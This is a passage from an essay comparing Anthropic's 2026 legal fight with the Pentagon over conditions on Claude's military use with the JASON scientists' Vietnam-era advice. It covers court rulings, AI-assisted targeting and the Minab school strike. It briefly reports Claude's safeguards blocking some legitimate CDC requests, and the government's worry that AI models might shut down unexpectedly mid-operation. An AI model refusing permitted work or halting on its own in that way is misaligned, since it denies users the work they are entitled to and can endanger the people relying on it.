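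On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. A few days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

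### What a supplier can withhold

The Jasons sold advice, so once McNamara had their report, he could build the barrier without them. Starbird's engineers soon took over the work of improving it. Anthropic, by contrast, sells a product that goes out of date, and only Anthropic can make the next version.

This gives the company some bargaining power, but Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in Lin's court. The Pentagon had at first alleged that it could, with Michael warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its two conditions, which existed only in the contract.

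A developer's real power lies in deciding what to build into each new model and whether to sell it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the safeguards in the ordinary commercial version of Claude blocked some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The restriction was unplanned, but it shows how a supplier's choices can limit what a customer does. The JASON scientists had no way to make the sensors beside the Ho Chi Minh Trail work only while the bombing of the North was paused, because the sensors reported trucks to whoever had the receiver.

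The government came to argue that this power was itself the danger. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them properly, according to Fortune (2026). Lin answered that this was equally true of every other company's models, as the government had conceded. The Washington majority was more sympathetic to the government. It accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also worried that an operation could fail because of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

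That worry is reasonable, because soldiers need to know what their equipment will do, and a restriction they discover in battle could get people killed. But it is a weaker argument against the two restrictions in dispute, because Anthropic had written them down and discussed them with the Pentagon for months. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

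The Pentagon evidently still wanted Anthropic's products. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials and Amodei discussed how they might work together on Mythos, a powerful new model. No official sought Kistiakowsky's help in this way after he resigned.

A supplier also has much more to lose than an adviser. A Jason who resigned gave up roughly $200 a day and kept his professorship. Anthropic told Lin's court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Its commercial interests make its motives harder to judge, because a public stand on principle can attract staff and customers. Michael accused the company of leaking the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who disliked Trump.

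### How easily the Pentagon could replace it

Hegseth was right that other companies would sell to him. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just gained from his company's loss.

But the Pentagon could not replace Claude at once. In March it was the only commercial AI system approved for classified use, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*, and the Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it, so Anthropic's refusal could cause a delay of some months. If the Jasons had refused in 1966, the sensor network would probably have come a year or more later. A refusal by one group would not have kept the technology from the armed forces for long in either case.

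A joint refusal might have worked. If all four companies with awards from 2025 had insisted on the same two conditions, Hegseth would have had few comparable American suppliers left. Some of their staff seem to have wanted something like this. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they acted as private individuals, and their employers could keep negotiating. The Jasons had been no more united than these companies were.

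### What a supplier can know

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, the American military relied heavily on Claude to choose targets, mainly through the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence to help officers find and select them. The data company Palantir is Maven's lead contractor, and the Brennan Center lists Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen among the other places where armed forces have used the system. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The Examiner credits Claude with making this possible, but no published evidence separates Claude's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

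That morning two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to a military record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis, also treats the strike as an intelligence failure.

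The part AI played is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Its investigation relied on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but they do not support its headline, which presents AI as the main cause. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. By late October the Pentagon had not published its review.

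None of this shows whether Claude had anything to do with the school. Maven is older than Claude and contains other software, so a recommendation from Maven may not have come from Claude.

Anthropic had no way to find out for itself, because it cannot see what military users ask Claude. The military version has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. It could see much more of how some of America's enemies used Claude. In September, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) covered a report in which Anthropic revealed that an Iran-linked group had used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

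Even asking how the military had used its technology could harm a developer. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about the part its technology had played. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael still wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, and the Pentagon used this to justify the designation.

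The Jasons knew much more than an AI developer that cannot see how the armed forces use its product. The barrier committee could question McNamara directly, and by the end of 1967 Kistiakowsky had learned enough to know when to leave. A developer without that view may not learn enough to know when it should withdraw.

Anthropic's two conditions would probably not have ruled out the strike on the school in Minab. The strike had nothing to do with surveillance of Americans, and it was not autonomous if a person approved the target.

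### Does more precise targeting reduce harm?

Many supporters of military AI argue that it will save civilians by making attacks more accurate. This is a new form of the argument for substitution, in which a better way of attacking was also supposed to reduce killing.

There is a good case for using AI to check targets. Many civilians die because somebody has misidentified a building or trusted an old record. Software can compare long lists of targets with recent images and reports much faster than tired analysts can, and alert them that a former barracks now has a playground. At Minab, an automatic check against newer images might have caught the mistake. American commanders in the region seem to have drawn that conclusion. After the strike, they tightened their procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Better identification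 might also have saved lives in Laos, where the sensors could not distinguish soldiers from conscripted villagers.

The best evidence against the claim that AI makes war less deadly for civilians comes from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting there and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the Americans introduced it. That does not prove that AI caused the rise, because the campaign may have changed in other ways at the same time. But people who make the claim should be able to point to a campaign where AI did reduce civilian deaths.

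The argument that greater accuracy reduces harm also fails if AI increases the number of strikes enough to offset the lower error rate. Suppose 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong place and AI cuts this to 1 per cent. At 100 strikes a day, mistakes fall from two to one. If AI also lets the armed forces make 1,000 strikes a day, mistakes rise to ten. Assuming each mistake does the same damage, halving the error rate reduces total harm only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

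Somebody therefore has to decide not to use the greater efficiency for more attacks. The substitution argument had the same gap in 1966, when it depended on a bombing halt that nobody had promised. A quicker campaign may end a war sooner, in which case the daily rate is misleading. But that depends on how the enemy responds, and the Jasons' design failed partly because they got that wrong.

The error rate may not fall either, if commanders treat the software as a reason to employ fewer people. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon had gutted its civilian-protection office and relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. If this is right, AI had replaced some of the checking.

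### Taking part or staying out

The case for supplying the armed forces on conditions is stronger for Anthropic than it was for the Jasons. For almost two years the Pentagon accepted a contract that ruled out two dangerous uses, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon broke the terms. Amodei could tell officials in detail where his company's models fail, which few outsiders could have done. His refusal also mattered more because the armed forces already depended on Claude. They would be unlikely to have spent months bargaining with a company that had never sold them anything, and the public might then never have heard about the "all lawful uses" demand. If Anthropic had never supplied the Pentagon, the Pentagon would probably have bought from companies that, by Hegseth's account, did not share Anthropic's concerns.

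A person can also favor supplying militaries for reasons that don't depend on restraining anyone, such as a belief that democracies need good weapons and that most military uses of AI are legitimate. Amodei's position was close to this. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and objected only in "a narrow set of cases".

Those who would abstain can answer that Anthropic helped to create the problem. The Nation points out that the company actively sought its Pentagon contract and had already licensed its technology to Palantir. A Jason could quit simply by no longer attending the summer study, but by the time Anthropic refused the new terms, Claude was part of the system that chose targets in Iran, and the company could not remove it. Hegseth told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it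 was unhelpful.

The case for taking part is also weaker when a supplier is easy to replace. If a competitor can do the same work within months, the supplier's conditions only delay the uses it fears, and it shares responsibility for everything they allow. In Anthropic's case, the conditions allowed most of what an army does in a war. A company that abstains gives up its influence over the contract, but it does not have to defend uses that it cannot see. A government might still try to compel it, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests.

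Others object that the armed forces should have AI without a company's conditions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that an essential supplier should keep control over lawful military uses. Voters did not choose Amodei, whereas they can at least remove a president. This is a serious argument against letting companies decide how a country fights, but a seller who states its terms in advance is not commanding anyone. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government can choose not to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

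The September ruling makes that middle course riskier. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". Unless the full court overturns the ruling, a company that wants to limit how the armed forces use its models has good reason to settle those limits before selling to them, or not to sell to them at all.
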